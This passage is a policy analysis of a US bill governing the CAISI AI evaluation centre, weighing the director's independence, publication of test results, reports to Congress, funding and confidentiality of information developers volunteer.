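| Fixed term for the director | Dismissal over a finding | Nothing |
| Published criteria | Choosing targets for political reasons | A public definition of the systems it covers, within 180 days |
| Summaries with secrets removed | Suppressed results | The director may publish assessments but doesn't have to |
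| Reports to legislators | Officials control what Congress learns | A yearly report on budget, staffing and new AI abilities, but not on individual tests |
| Second evaluator | Mistakes and pressure at the first | Permission to share information with foreign institutes, except those in adversary countries |

The bill would make the centre harder to close, but it would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, who would have no protection from dismissal, and an official who can dismiss the director can influence what the director publishes. The bill does give the centre a better way to influence policy than moving staff to the White House. The centre would stay in NIST, while its director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

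A fixed term helps only if the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. In the United States, courts may strike down such limits, as the Supreme Court did in 2020 with one that protected the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A safeguard that is easier to adopt would require whoever removes the director to send Congress a signed statement of the reasons, although that official could still invent them.

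Criteria for choosing models should come with criteria for publishing results. If the centre commits before a test to publish a summary whatever the outcome, officials can't decide whether to publish based on how convenient the result is. Without telling an attacker how to defeat a safeguard, the summary could give the model, the dates, how much access the developer allowed, and whether the evaluator left out anything important.

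Legislators can read classified material that is withheld from the public. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it restricts access to advanced models, and requested an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The centre could use the same format to report every test to legislators, including tests whose results officials had withheld, and to name those officials. This works only if legislators from both parties receive the report, since a president's allies may not want to embarrass him.

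The simplest way to improve the centre's expertise is to give it more money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount, and another to lift a limit of 15 on the experts the centre could hire on special terms. Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISI would benefit from more resources and that specialists could easily earn more in private companies, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. He suggests recruiting them for short "tours of duty". That would bring in current knowledge, but people who expect to return to a developer in two years may not want to offend one. The centre would therefore need rules on which companies they could test and how soon they could go to work for those companies.

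A second evaluator can catch what the first one misses. If each has a 50% chance of noticing an omission and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 75%. The gain is smaller if both rely on the same documents from the developer. A second American agency would add skill but would answer to the same president. Britain's AISI does not, so it is a better check on the political use of evaluations in Washington. However, British ministers have their own reasons to please AI companies, and the White House has reportedly asked developers to delay British access. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent body led by industry, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It would be more independent of politicians but more vulnerable to capture by the industry.

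### What to publish and what to keep confidential

When an evaluator publishes its findings, developers have more reason to fix weaknesses, because they expect customers to read about them. If it also publishes its methods, other researchers can find its mistakes. If it publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether it found no problems, didn't look, or found problems that officials suppressed.

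But publication also increases what a developer loses by reporting. In the earlier example, a developer lost 10 by reporting a hazard and repairing it, and expected to lose 18 by concealing it. If publicity adds more than 8 to the loss from reporting, the developer will conceal the hazard. Suppose bad press would add 12 on the day of the report but only 4 after the repair. A promise to delay publication until the repair would then be enough to make the developer report.

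The evaluator could also publish summaries of its own tests by default, after giving developers time to fix any problems, while keeping confidential the internal test records that developers volunteer. Developers would then know that disclosing a failed internal test would not automatically make it public.

H.R. 9363 gives volunteered information strong protection, perhaps too strong. The centre could not make the information public without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer admitted that its model gave working instructions for a pathogen, officials might have to rediscover the hazard before they could order the model's withdrawal. Congress could avoid this by excluding a short list of extreme hazards from the protection.

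The bill also leaves unclear what counts as volunteered information. It lets the director publish the centre's evaluations, but a developer could argue that everything the centre learned from the developer's model was information the company "provided". If a court agreed, the company could veto publication of its own bad results. Congress could prevent this by stating that the results of a government test belong to the government, even if the test ran on the developer's computers.
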